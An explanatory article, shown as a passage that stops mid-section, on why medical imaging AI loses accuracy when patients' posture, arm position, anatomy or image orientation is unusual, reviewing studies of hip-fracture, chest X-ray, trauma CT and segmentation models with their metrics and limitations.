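# Why medical imaging AI fails when anatomy appears in unfamiliar positions

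## What counts as an unfamiliar position in a medical scan?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray or other scan and returns something a clinician can use, such as an outline of the liver or an assessment of whether a bone looks broken. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers come close to those that experts gave for a large set of example images, called the training set. These images look much alike because hospital staff put patients into the same few positions every day. An unfamiliar position is a departure from that routine, and it can come from the patient's posture, the patient's anatomy or the way a computer stored the image.

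### How the images come about

An X-ray picture, or radiograph, is a kind of shadow. A tube on one side of the patient sends out X-rays, and a flat detector on the other side records what gets through. Bone absorbs more X-rays than soft tissue does. Everything along the path of a ray appears at the same spot in the image, so the ribs, heart and spine overlap.

Computed tomography (CT) removes the overlap by measuring from all around the body. A motorised table carries the patient through a circular opening while an X-ray source circles the body about once a second and sends out a narrow, fan-shaped beam, according to the FDA, the US devices regulator. The University of Michigan's *X-Ray Computed Tomography* describes a scanner in which some 700 detectors turn with the source and record a profile of the weakened beam every fraction of a degree. A computer reconstructs a cross-section, or slice,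 from these profiles. It can then stack successive slices into a three-dimensional image, as *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from the US research institute NIBIB, explains. The smallest unit of the stack is the voxel, a pixel with depth.

### Where staff put the patient, and why

Frontal chest views are named for the direction of the beam, according to teaching notes from King's College London. The beam enters through the patient's back in a posteroanterior (PA) view, with the chest facing the detector, and through the front in an anteroposterior (AP) view. The American College of Radiology's practice standard, *Chest Radiography*, describes the routine examination as a PA view and a left lateral (side) view, both with the patient upright. It allows portable radiographs for some groups, including trauma patients.

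Direction matters because X-rays spread out from the tube, so an organ farther from the detector casts a larger shadow. The magnification is the distance from tube to detector divided by the distance from tube to organ. For example, if the detector is 180 cm from the tube and the heart is 10 cm in front of the detector, the heart appears 180/170, or about 1.06, times its true size. With a mobile unit 100 cm from a detector behind the patient's back, and the heart 20 cm from that detector, the heart appears 100/80, or 1.25, times its true size, which can be enough to make a healthy heart look enlarged.

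Posture also changes how the chest looks in a scan. Standing keeps excess blood from filling the vessels of the lungs, according to AuntMinnie's *Good positioning is key to PA chest x-ray exams*. Lying on the back (supine) widens the outline of the heart and the tissues around it, according to the reference site Radiopaedia, which also describes the supine AP view as common in trauma. Free fluid in the chest sinks to the base of the lungs when a patient stands and spreads out behind the lungs when the patient lies down. A radiologist comparing images from different weeks needs the patient to be in the same posture in both, or a change in posture will look like a change in the illness.

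For CT, patients usually lie on their backs (supine) and enter the scanner head first, but they may lie face down (prone) for colon examinations, according to *A Tool for Automatic Estimation of Patient Position in Spinal CT Data*, an unreviewed preprint by Jakubicek, Vicar and Chmelik (2020). In *The influence of arm positions on abdominal image quality*, Speelman, Brocx and colleagues (2019) reviewed eight studies with 1,421 patients and describe a standard two-stage whole-body scan in which the arms lie at the patient's sides for the head and neck, then go above the head for the chest and abdomen.

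Arm bones that lie level with the liver absorb the lower-energy X-rays first, which raises the beam's average energy. This effect, called beam hardening, causes reconstruction errors along the beam's path that appear as dark and bright streaks in the slice. With an arm on each side, the streaks can form a bar across the abdomen.

### What injury does to the routine

Many injured patients cannot follow the rule of raising their arms. *Changing the Patient's Position* (Graef, Bressem and colleagues, 2022) reports that two German trauma centres keep the arms down if doctors suspect a fracture of the shoulder girdle or damage to the nerves there, or if the patient's circulation is unstable. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Major adult trauma radiology guidance* (2024) makes whole-body CT the default for severely injured adults in the UK, and its example protocol bases arm position on the patient's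 condition. The guidance also tells staff to immobilise a suspected spinal injury before the scan, which may itself make the standard position impossible.

Scanning with the arms down is a recognised alternative to raising them. The European guideline by Wirth, Hebebrand and colleagues (2020), in *European Society of Emergency Radiology*, recommends raised arms for stable patients without a significant shoulder injury, because this lowers the radiation dose. For unstable patients it recommends crossing the arms over the trunk, which is quick and spreads the streaks caused by the arms along the body.

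Hospitals vary considerably in how often they scan trauma patients with their arms down. AuntMinnieEurope's *How to win 'ongoing battle' over CT dose in trauma* reports an audit of all 56 whole-body trauma scans that Oxford's university hospitals performed in November 2016. The arms were down in 51 scans, and 36 of those had streaks across the abdomen. The audit covers only one month at one trust, and the article is a trade journalist's account of a conference presentation. In *Whole-body CT in polytrauma patients*, Karlo, Gnannt and colleagues (2011) counted 142 patients in Zurich over about two months, of whom 50 had both arms up, 50 had both down and 42 had one down.

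Karlo and colleagues then compared three arm placements, with 50 patients in each group. In the new one, the forearms rested on a large pillow on the chest. Two radiologists graded the images after a colleague had cropped the arms out of view.

| | Arms above the head | Arms alongside the body | Forearms on a chest pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent images of every structure graded | 42% | 2% | 10% |
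| At least one structure unreadable | 8% | 22% | 20% |
| Patients with unreadable images because of the arms | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Estimated radiation dose (mSv) | 16.1 | 21.2 | 21.9 |

The patients were not randomised. The first two groups were patients whose arms staff had or had not raised, and the pillow group came afterwards. The paper's arithmetic is also slightly off (its counts for the pillow group add up to 51), so the broad gap is more reliable than the exact percentages. The gap persists with newer software. Graef and colleagues used a more modern reconstruction method and still found artefacts from the arms in 87% of 115 scans with the arms down and in none of 239 scans with the arms up, though their readers could tell which scans were which.

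The streaks usually don't seem to matter much to a human reader. The Oxford audit found no major discrepancy between preliminary reports and senior radiologists' readings, but both were based on the same streaky images, so neither could include what the streaks had hidden. Speelman and colleagues mention two cases in which artefacts hid injuries that later examinations revealed.

An arms-down scan differs from a routine one in two ways, because the arms are in the frame and streaks run through the image of the organs. If a model fails on such a scan, the failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

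### Image, posture and anatomy

People use "unfamiliar position" for three situations that call for different responses.

The stored image may have an unfamiliar orientation, either rotated or mirrored, even though the patient lay normally. For example, if a radiographer saves a chest radiograph flipped left to right, the heart appears on the right. For CT, Jakubicek and colleagues count 24 ways to orient a volume using quarter-turns, only eight of which correspond to official patient positions. The other 16 are impossible in a scanner, but they appear in research databases after someone transfers or rewrites the files, often without the header that recorded how the patient lay. Mirror images are additional to these 24 because rotation can't produce them.

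The patient may also actually be lying differently, like the driver with a broken shoulder whose arms stay at his sides. His liver is in its usual place, but its surroundings have changed. In other postures, gravity also shifts the organs a little. The file header may record that he lay on his back, but not where his arms were. For bedside radiographs, AuntMinnie's *Mastering AP and lateral positioning for chest x-ray* warns that the true position of a patient in a hospital bed is often unknown.

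Finally, a patient's organs may be in unusual places even when staff position the patient correctly. In complete situs inversus, a rare inborn condition, the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored, with the heart and stomach on the right and the liver on the left. Researchers have also used mirrored organs to test large AI models. Injury can displace organs too, as when a torn diaphragm lets the stomach slide up into the chest.

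The distinction matters because nearly identical images can require opposite responses. If a radiograph shows the heart on the right because someone saved it backwards, the correct response is to flip it. If the patient has situs inversus, flipping it erases the finding, and a surgeon may look for the appendix on the wrong side. The shapes of the organs do little to distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart takes outside information, such as the metal "R" or "L" that the radiographer placed beside the patient, which appears reversed in a mirrored file.

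### Why ordinary scans fill the training set

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution if it differs from the data a model was trained on in a way that can change how well the model works. The same image can therefore be out-of-distribution for one model but not another. An arms-down CT is out-of-distribution for a network trained on outpatient scans, but ordinary for one trained on Oxford's trauma scans. A model's earlier results are a poor guide to how it will perform on an out-of-distribution image, though it may still work well.

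Training sets lean towards standard views for several reasons. Developers usually draw on hospital archives, which reflect each hospital's protocols. Some developers also discard scans with heavy artefacts or missing parts because experts find these slow to label. Many programs need the body in one fixed position, as Jakubicek and colleagues point out, so developers rotate every volume to match before training.

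Overall accuracy hides poor performance on rare positions. If a model is right on 95% of 9,900 routine trunk scans and on half of 100 scans with the arms down, its overall accuracy is 94.55%. Getting every arms-down scan right would add only half a percentage point, so these scans have little influence on training, and a developer who watches the overall figure has little reason to examine them.

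### How researchers score a model

The right score depends on the task. In classification, the model gives one answer for the whole image, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". In detection, it also marks where the finding is, usually with a box. In segmentation, it labels each pixel or voxel with the structure it belongs to.

For segmentation the usual measure is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels the model labelled as spleen and B is the set an expert labelled, then

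Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars mean "number of voxels in" and A∩B is the overlap. Say the model marks 80 voxels, the expert marks 100, and they share 72. The score is 2 × 72 / 180 = 0.80. Identical outlines score 1. A flawless spleen drawn on the wrong side of the body scores 0, exactly like a random blob there, so a low Dice score does not reveal what kind of mistake the model made.

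HD95 instead measures the distance between the two outlines. For every point on each outline, software finds the nearest point on the other, and HD95 is the 95th percentile of those distances in millimetres (some programs calculate each direction separately and report the larger value). Lower is better. Leaving out the largest 5% of distances keeps a few stray points from dominating the result. If 8 of 200 distances are 60 mm and the rest are below 2 mm, HD95 stays below 2 mm, but if 20 of them are 60 mm, it rises to 60 mm. Dice and HD95 can disagree sharply. A model that outlines a 1,000-voxel spleen perfectly but adds a stray patch of 100 voxels on the far side of the abdomen still has a Dice score of 0.95, while its HD95 may exceed 100 mm. If the model finds no spleen, there is no distance to measure, so it helps to check how a study counted such cases.

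Classification has two measures of its own, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Among 100 patients with a fracture and 900 without, a model with 90% for both catches 90 fractures and raises 90 false alarms.

Both figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a case as diseased. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two fractures score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy bones score 0.6 and 0.1. The fracture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fracture and a healthy bone, so the AUC is 0.75.

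That convenience becomes a drawback when position changes. If an odd posture halves all four scores, their order and the AUC stay the same, but with the threshold at 0.5 the model now misses both fractures instead of one. A pooled AUC can also look excellent when the model performs badly on a small group of patients, which is why the auditors of one hip-fracture model examined its errors group by group.

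## What goes wrong when imaging models read trauma patients?

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues showed that their hip-fracture model outperformed radiologists, and they also published its worst mistakes. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), they tested the model on emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The model reads a frontal X-ray of one hip and scores how likely the upper end of the thigh bone is to be broken. It dates from 2017, so current software may do better.

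### The hip-fracture model and its ten errors

The training set held 45,786 images of single hips, 4,861 of them with a fracture. The test set held 4,577 hips from other patients, all of whom had come through the emergency department. The researchers identified fractures in the test set by combining X-ray reports with later CT or MRI scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures, so few of the diagnoses depend on the X-ray alone.

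Five radiologists, three of them bone and joint specialists, read 200 of the broken hips and 200 of the unbroken ones. The model's AUC was 0.994 and theirs was 0.969. With the threshold at 0.62, the model detected 95.5% of the fractures and correctly classified 99.5% of the unbroken hips, and no doctor in the study matched either figure.

The size of that lead depends partly on how the researchers scored the doctors. They could answer that a hip was definitely broken, or that it was probably broken but needed further imaging, and only the definite answer counted as a positive. A radiologist who correctly suspected a fracture but wanted a CT scan to confirm it therefore got no credit. When the researchers counted suspected fractures too, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

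The model's rates work out to nine missed fractures and one false alarm in 400 images. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked for a pattern in the ten errors and noticed that hips with abnormal bone appeared more often than expected. A second review of the 400 images found six such hips. They had either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the joint) or Paget's disease, in which bone renews itself too fast and becomes enlarged and misshapen. The model got three of the six wrong. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), identifies these errors as one false alarm and two missed fractures.

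The 50% error rate is far higher than the overall rate of 2.5%, but it comes from only six patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The audit recommended watching for false alarms in deformed hips and possibly no longer using the model on them if the problem proved real.

In another of the missed fractures, the broken ends had moved far apart, and the outer edge of the femoral neck, the short section of bone between the ball of the hip joint and the shaft of the thighbone, was clearly disrupted. Oakden-Rayner called it "an extremely obvious fracture" in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*.

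The team based its explanation on heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists trace from the pelvis onto the thigh bone and that a fracture often interrupts. The maps almost never highlighted the outer edge, even when the hip was visibly broken there and the model classified it correctly. In the missed case, a plausible unbroken curve was still visible along the inner edge. The displaced pieces may have lined up to form a false Shenton's line, leading the model to classify the hip as intact.

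The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is a guess. It is based on one such error, and heat maps of this kind have known failings. Oakden-Rayner's thesis describes the explanation as speculative.

The team sorted the fractures by displacement and found an AUC of 1.000 both for the 74 severe ones, where the bone had shifted by more than half its width, and for the 56 moderate ones. The model could reach this AUC and still miss an obvious fracture because AUC only measures how well the scores rank fractures above unbroken hips. If the researchers compared each subgroup with all 200 unbroken hips, the missed fracture must have scored below the threshold of 0.62 but above nearly every unbroken hip. A lower threshold would then have caught it with few extra false alarms, and the false Shenton's line would explain a reduced score rather than a complete failure to separate this hip from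 healthy ones.

The threshold caused more problems when the team tested the model on 81 hips from Stanford in California, 40 of them broken. The AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers considered clinically unusable. They had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%, which reduced specificity to 87.8%. Oakden-Rayner writes in the thesis that the team had no reasonable explanation. Nothing suggests that the Stanford patients lay differently. A change of hospital can evidently lower a model's sensitivity by 20 percentage points, so a poor result on trauma patients at a new site is weak evidence that their position was the cause.

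AuntMinnie reports that another hip-fracture model found all seven fractures in which the bone had stayed in place but missed 27 of 456 displaced ones. Seven is too few to show that displacement makes a fracture harder for the model to find, but the 27 misses show that the Adelaide miss was not an isolated case. The model also caught 87% of fractures on X-rays with a metal implant and 95% on X-rays without one, though only 32 of the X-rays with implants showed a fracture.

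The Adelaide model has no result for implants because its developers excluded them. They started with 64,858 pelvic X-ray studies and dropped 30,186 that had no frontal film. They then split the remaining films into left and right hips and removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hips (27%) because they contained metalwork, reasoning that a fracture after surgery looks like a different kind of injury. They applied the same rules to the test images. The published accuracy therefore doesn't apply to patients whom staff could X-ray only from the side, or to those who break a hip that surgeons have already repaired.

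None of the study's subgroups is based on the patient's position. The misses in diseased and displaced bone are errors on atypical anatomy in films taken from the standard direction.

### Chest films of patients lying on their backs

Posture should matter more in chest X-rays, because most are taken with the person standing, unlike most trauma films. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program designed to detect more than 100 findings. Its developer had trained it on over 500,000 chest X-rays, each labelled by three radiologists.

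The test used supine films of 1,404 patients with blunt injuries at a major trauma centre in Melbourne. Each patient also had a chest CT within 24 hours of the X-ray, typically within an hour and a half, and the CT report served as the reference standard. The researchers compared the program with the radiologist's original report, written before the CT. The program could not process four films. The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second.

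| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Radiologists | Annalise CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | 349 | 32.4% / 98.8% | 41.1% / 92.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 172 | 33.1% / 99.4% | 39.2% / 99.8% |
| Collarbone fracture | 79 | 54.4% / 99.8% | 55.7% / 97.2% |
| Shoulder blade fracture | 55 | 27.3% / 99.6% | 34.6% / 95.2% |
| Partial lung collapse | 37 | 10.8% / 99.9% | 36.1% / 98.5% |
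| Upper arm fracture | 31 | 67.7% / 99.9% | 32.3% / 99.4% |
| Air in the centre of the chest | 27 | 11.1% / 99.9% | 11.1% / 100% |

Gipson and colleagues compared the program with radiologists on each finding using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The program scored higher than the radiologists on pneumothorax and partial lung collapse, lower on the three bones of the shoulder region, and about the same on the other two findings.

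The three losses have different causes. For the collarbone and the shoulder blade, the program found slightly more fractures than the radiologists did but raised many more false alarms (37 versus 3 for the collarbone, and 64 versus 5 for the shoulder blade). In the upper arm, it missed 21 of 31 fractures, while the radiologists missed 10. The researchers point out that the radiologists may have known where the patient was hurt or seen separate X-rays of the shoulder, while the program had only the chest film.

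The program's wins also deserve somewhat less weight, because a radiologist who knows a CT is coming may write a short report and leave out a partly collapsed lung as unimportant. The researchers raise this possibility themselves.

The model's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 39%, well below the 70% that Gipson and colleagues quote from a pooled analysis of ten earlier studies. They suggest that patients lying down may have contributed to the gap, but they put more weight on the reference standard. Most earlier studies asked experts to read the same X-ray as the model, so a pneumothorax that no expert could see on it didn't count as a miss. Suppose CT shows 100 pneumothoraces, 45 of them are visible to experts on X-rays, and a model finds 39 of those 45. Its sensitivity is 39% against CT and 87% against the experts.

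The radiologists' 33% detection rate supports this interpretation. If people and software both miss most of the cases, much of the information is probably absent from the film. Posture may be part of the reason, since air in the chest of someone lying flat collects at the front, where a frontal X-ray shows no clear edge. That would limit any reader of supine X-rays, not just AI. The study included only supine patients, so it can't show how much posture contributed to the cases missed by the program or the radiologists.

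Two errors are more closely related to unfamiliar appearance. In one, the program missed a pneumothorax that a radiologist recognised from the deep sulcus sign, a recess beside the diaphragm that can look unusually deep when there is loose air in the chest of a patient lying on their back. A visible chest drain may have alerted the radiologist. In the other, the program reported air at the top of both lungs in a 76-year-old woman who had none, possibly because part of her right lung had collapsed and changed the shading of the film.

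Chest drains can also mislead models. Oakden-Rayner's thesis describes a pneumothorax model that had learned to detect the drains used to treat the condition but had not adequately learned to detect the condition itself. Such a model would do worst on new trauma patients, who have no drain yet. This flaw has nothing to do with posture, and nothing in the Melbourne data shows that Annalise CXR had it. The thesis also cites work by DeGrave and colleagues in which shoulder position and the side markers on the film could mislead a Covid-19 detection model. So posture can affect a chest model's output, but the Melbourne study wasn't designed to detect that.

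The study probably also left out many of the worst-injured patients. It included only patients whose X-ray report came before the CT. The researchers say this likely excluded most major trauma, where the CT follows quickly, and most patients who arrived outside working hours. The excluded patients may be the hardest for staff to position.

Gipson and colleagues conclude that the program performed comparably to radiologists. They describe their test as independent, but their affiliations include Harrison.ai, a Sydney company linked to the developer. They also state that the program's specificity was above 95% for every finding, but in their results the figure for rib fractures is 92.9%, with 75 false alarms against the radiologists' 13.

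### When another organ is injured

Trauma patients lie differently from routine patients, and they also often have several injuries at once. *Beyond Calibration*, an unreviewed preprint by Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026), examines how having several injuries affects a model's false alarms for traumatic bowel injury. This injury affects 2–5% of patients with blunt injuries to the abdomen and is dangerous to miss. Its signs on CT can range from faint streaks in the fat around the bowel to free air in the abdomen.

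The researchers tested five models. Two were foundation models, which developers train on large and varied collections so that others can reuse them for new tasks. MedCLIP (2022) was trained on 217,000 medical images paired with text. The researchers used it without further training, checking each scan against five written prompts and counting the scan as positive if at least four matched. RadDINO converts an image into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those numbers. The other three models were built for the task and trained on the scans of 3,147 trauma patients, 71 of whom had a bowel injury. One of them, by Team Oxygen, had won a competition on the same data.

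The main test set had 42 patients with a bowel injury and 58 who had an injury to the liver, spleen or kidney but not the bowel. The researchers also ran the models on 50 patients with nothing wrong in the abdomen. Since no one in these last two groups had a bowel injury, every positive was a false alarm, and the rarity of bowel injuries can't explain a difference in their false alarm rates.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, healthy abdomen | Specificity, other organ injured | AUC |
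|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% | 0.64 |
| RadDINO | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.68 |
| Basic convolutional network | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% | 0.64 |
| Transformer | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 0.58 |
| Team Oxygen | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

MedCLIP wrongly flagged a bowel injury in 8 of the 50 patients with a healthy abdomen and in 39 of the 58 with another injured organ. Raythatha and colleagues call this organ confusion. A torn liver, like a torn bowel, leaks fluid into the abdomen, and a model that responds to fluid without identifying its source will flag the bowel. Both foundation models were trained mostly on chest images, so bowel injuries were probably also out-of-distribution for them.

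The finding that other injuries cause false alarms seems well supported, at least for MedCLIP. The size of the drop is less certain for the other models, because the researchers took the 50 patients with healthy abdomens from the training data. A model trained on a patient's scan and the correct answer can easily score 100% on that scan. MedCLIP had no such training, so this problem doesn't affect its 51-point drop.

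Raythatha and colleagues also conclude that training on labelled trauma scans reduces organ confusion, since specificity fell by only 12 points for Team Oxygen's model. The table supports this conclusion less well. Team Oxygen's model rarely flagged anyone, which by itself keeps false alarms low, and it missed 25 of the 42 patients who had a bowel injury. In the test set where every patient without a bowel injury had another injured organ, MedCLIP and Team Oxygen's model both had an AUC of 0.64. On this evidence, the specialised model was no better than MedCLIP at telling a bowel injury from an injury to another organ, and the two models mainly differed in how readily they flagged patients.

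All five AUCs are poor. The paper notes that eight winning models in the competition had averaged 0.85 for bowel injuries. The figures here are probably lower partly because the test set contained no easy negatives, although the paper doesn't test that directly.

The researchers project that at the natural bowel injury rate of 2.3%, only about 3% of the foundation models' alarms would be correct. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes every patient without a bowel injury has another injured organ. With MedCLIP's specificity for healthy abdomens, it would be about 12%.

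Raythatha and colleagues' result complicates any claim about the effect of position, although they did not study it. Unstable patients whose arms stay down may well have more injuries elsewhere. If a model raises more false alarms on arms-down scans, the cause could be another injury, such as a bleeding spleen, rather than the position of the arms.

### Models that did well on trauma patients

Some models developed on routine patients also work well on trauma patients. In *Clinical evaluation of automated segmentation for body composition analysis* (2022), researchers trained a network on scans of 3,413 people who had surgery for abdominal cancer and then tested it on 536 patients with multiple serious injuries. The network outlines the muscle, the fat under the skin and the fat around the organs on a single CT slice at the level of the third lumbar vertebra, in the lower back. Doctors can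 use the results to look for muscle wasting.

The researchers compared the network's measurements with a human expert's using Lin's concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical. The coefficient was 0.92 for the amount of muscle, 0.94 for how dense the muscle appeared on the scan, and 0.99 for each kind of fat. These figures pool all 536 patients, regardless of arm position.

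This is evidence against the idea that models trained on routine patients generally fail on severely injured ones. But the task allows much more room for error than finding a small tear in the spleen. Fat and muscle differ clearly in brightness on CT, and both take up a large part of the slice. The study's measurements are also mostly totals, so an outline that is too large in one place and too small in another can still give the right answer. When a panel of clinicians rated some of the outlines, their ratings correlated with the Dice score but not with the accuracy of the body measurements.

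Fracture detection is a harder task. In *Automated fracture screening using an object detection algorithm*, Inoue, Maki and colleagues (2022) used whole-body CT scans of trauma patients to build a model that draws boxes around fractures of the pelvis, ribs and spine. Ridley, in *AI can improve fracture detection on whole-body trauma CT*, reports that the team used 5,217 slices from 181 patients for training and tuning, and 2,447 slices from another 19 patients for testing. On its own, the model found 78.6% of the fractures, and 64.8% of its detections were correct.

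Three orthopaedic surgeons then read the test scans with and without the model's help.

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with the model | Time alone | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon with 3 years' experience | 69.7% | 82.9% | 278 s | 162 s |
| Surgeon with 3 years' experience | 67.6% | 81.8% | 205 s | 145 s |
| Surgeon with 8 years' experience | 76.4% | 82.6% | 234 s | 156 s |

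With the model's help, all three surgeons found more fractures in less time, and according to Inoue and colleagues they did so without losing precision. The two less experienced surgeons improved most and ended up level with their senior colleague. Each surgeon also found more fractures than the model had found alone, so they were not merely copying its answers.

The main weakness is the small sample of 19 patients. Neighbouring slices of the same broken pelvis look much alike, so the 2,447 slices provide far less independent evidence than 2,447 unrelated slices would, and the very small p-values that Ridley quotes may overstate the certainty. The success also differs from that of the muscle and fat study because Inoue and colleagues trained their model on trauma scans, so the test patients resembled the ones it had learned from. Their result shows that a model can learn from trauma scans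 well enough to help surgeons, but not how a model trained only on routine scans would perform.

In *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients*, Stojanovski, Hönning and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals have successfully deployed software for the neck and for compression fractures, in which a vertebra collapses, but that tools covering the whole spine and every type of fracture are still lacking.

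### No direct test of arm position

None of these studies compares a model's accuracy on patients with their arms up and with their arms down. Two PubMed searches found no such comparison, though they could have missed preprints and conference papers. The research on arm position that Speelman and colleagues reviewed, and later work by Graef and colleagues, measured image quality for human readers and did not test any AI.

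Image quality does not reliably predict how a model will perform. Radiologists can usually cope with the streaks from lowered arms, but a network trained on few of them might mistake one for a tear in the liver. Or the streak might not affect its output, as the results for muscle and fat suggest can happen with large structures. It is plausible that lowered arms cause AI errors in trauma CT, but no one has yet measured whether they do.

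A research team could make this comparison without new scans by running an existing model on a collection like that of Graef and colleagues, who had 354 trauma scans already sorted by arm position. The difficult part would be finding arms-up and arms-down patients with similar injuries, because a simple comparison of the two groups could not separate the effect of arm position from the effects of the patients' injuries and other medical problems.

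## How far does accuracy fall when the patient is turned or lies differently?

No one seems to have isolated the effect of lowered arms on a model, but several teams have deliberately varied other aspects of position. They turned simulated patients in front of an X-ray detector, compared people lying face down with people lying on their backs, and gave a model upside-down X-rays of hands. The results ranged from no loss of accuracy to an average error of almost four years in estimating a child's bone age.

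### A chest turned a few degrees

For a frontal chest X-ray, the patient should face directly towards or away from the detector. If the patient twists, one collarbone appears closer to the spine than the other. Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data*, wanted software to check for this by outlining the collarbones. Archives hold mostly well-positioned films, so the team first tested how well such software works on the badly positioned ones it is meant to detect.

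The team set the angle themselves, so they did not have to estimate how far anyone had turned. A program made synthetic X-rays from CT scans of 116 people. It traced virtual rays from a source 150 cm from the patient to a detector 30 cm beyond, and added up how much the tissue along each path would absorb. It then moved the source around the body's long axis in steps of 2°, from 20° on one side to 20° on the other, which gave 21 images per patient. To get the correct answers, the team ran TotalSegmentator, a free program that outlines organs and bones in CT, and projected its collarbone outlines along the same paths. They kept 20 patients (420 images) for testing.

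Two of the models were trained only on real X-rays. One comes with TorchXRayVision, a public software library, and the researchers trained the other on their own collection of 3,434 X-rays. They sorted the test images into five groups by angle.

| Rotation | TorchXRayVision, Dice | TorchXRayVision, HD95 | Team's network, Dice | Team's network, HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° to −12° | 0.49 | 1,539 | 0.79 | 5.07 |
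| −10° to −4° | 0.58 | 1,797 | 0.83 | 4.38 |
| −2° to 2° | 0.62 | 1,914 | 0.84 | 4.15 |
| 4° to 10° | 0.60 | 1,871 | 0.86 | 4.01 |
| 12° to 20° | 0.53 | 1,630 | 0.77 | 4.84 |

The team's network stayed accurate for turns of up to 10°, but its Dice score fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for larger turns. Every group included the same 20 patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the drop. With so few patients, chance still affects the results and may explain why the network did slightly better at 4° to 10° than straight on.

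TorchXRayVision's Dice score fell by up to 0.14, but the model was already weak at this task, scoring only 0.42 on 350 real X-rays. Its HD95 figures are hard to interpret because Fok and colleagues give no unit, the values are hundreds of times larger than the other network's, and they improve as the patient turns while Dice gets worse. Something other than rotation probably affects them most, such as stray patches far from the collarbones or a mismatch in image scale.

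The score of the team's network fell more when synthetic X-rays replaced real ones than when the patient was rotated. It scored 0.93 on the real X-rays and 0.84 on synthetic ones of patients facing straight ahead. To separate the two effects, Fok and colleagues trained two more versions of the network. One also learned from 288 synthetic images of patients facing within 2° of straight ahead, and the other also learned from 2,016 synthetic images at all 21 angles.

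| Test images | Real X-rays only | Plus straight synthetic images | Plus synthetic images at all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, −20° to −12° | 0.791 | 0.871 | 0.885 |
| Synthetic, −2° to 2° | 0.838 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Synthetic, 12° to 20° | 0.767 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Real X-rays | 0.926 | 0.920 | 0.923 |

When the training set included all angles, turning the patient hardly reduced accuracy, and accuracy on real films stayed about the same. Most of the 3% to 15% improvement reported in the abstract has little to do with rotation. In the most turned groups, training on the 288 straight images alone produced between three-quarters and six-sevenths of the gain. The network learned from them what synthetic X-rays look like, and perhaps also how TotalSegmentator outlines a collarbone, since experts had drawn the outlines on the real films. The rotated images added a further 0.014 on one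 side and 0.029 on the other.

The team has not yet tested the improved network on real films of patients who stood crookedly, and lists this as future work. The simulated patients turn as rigid blocks, but real patients also move their shoulders and arms when they twist. The problem is still worth solving during training, because software can straighten a tilted film but cannot undo a turn around the body's long axis, which changes which structures overlap in the image.

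### Lying on one side or face down

*Automatic 3D liver location and segmentation via convolutional neural networks* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) contains an early report of trouble with posture, in a single scan. The team's program outlined the liver well on ten scans in a public competition, with an average overlap equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.97, but it did poorly on another scan, of a patient lying on one side. The team attributed this to the network's inability to recognise a rotated organ. They gave no score for the scan and did not report testing their explanation by turning the image upright and running the program again.

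A larger comparison comes from radiotherapy, where doctors want to know how much radiation each part of the heart will receive. Some breast cancer patients lie face down (prone) for treatment so that the breast hangs away from the chest. In *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography*, Rangnekar, Mankuzhy and colleagues (2025) tested models on the heart's four chambers and four great vessels: the aorta, the pulmonary artery, and the superior and inferior vena cava, which return blood to the heart.

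The researchers trained three of the four models on scans of supine lung cancer patients at their New York hospital. Two were versions of SMIT, a network pretrained on unlabelled CT scans. One version was then trained on 64 labelled scans and the other on 180. The third model was built with nnU-Net, a widely used package that configures a network to suit its training data, and was trained on the same 64 scans. The fourth was TotalSegmentator as its developers released it. The table gives the average HD95 in millimetres.

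| Model | 60 lung cancer patients, all supine | 65 breast cancer patients, 45 supine and 20 prone |
|---|---|---|
| SMIT, 64 scans | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| SMIT, 180 scans | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| nnU-Net, 64 scans | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| TotalSegmentator | 14.8 | 31.6 |

The nnU-Net figure for the breast cancer patients is uncertain. The paper also states that the model's error rose by 62% between the two groups, which would make it about 8.9 mm.

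These averages don't show the effect of posture alone, because the groups differ in other ways too. None of the breast cancer patients received contrast dye, which makes the heart's chambers easier to see, while some of the lung cancer patients did. Many of the breast cancer patients also held a deep breath during treatment. The fair comparison is between the 20 prone and 45 supine patients within the breast cancer group. Rangnekar and colleagues provide box plots and significance tests for that comparison instead of average distances.

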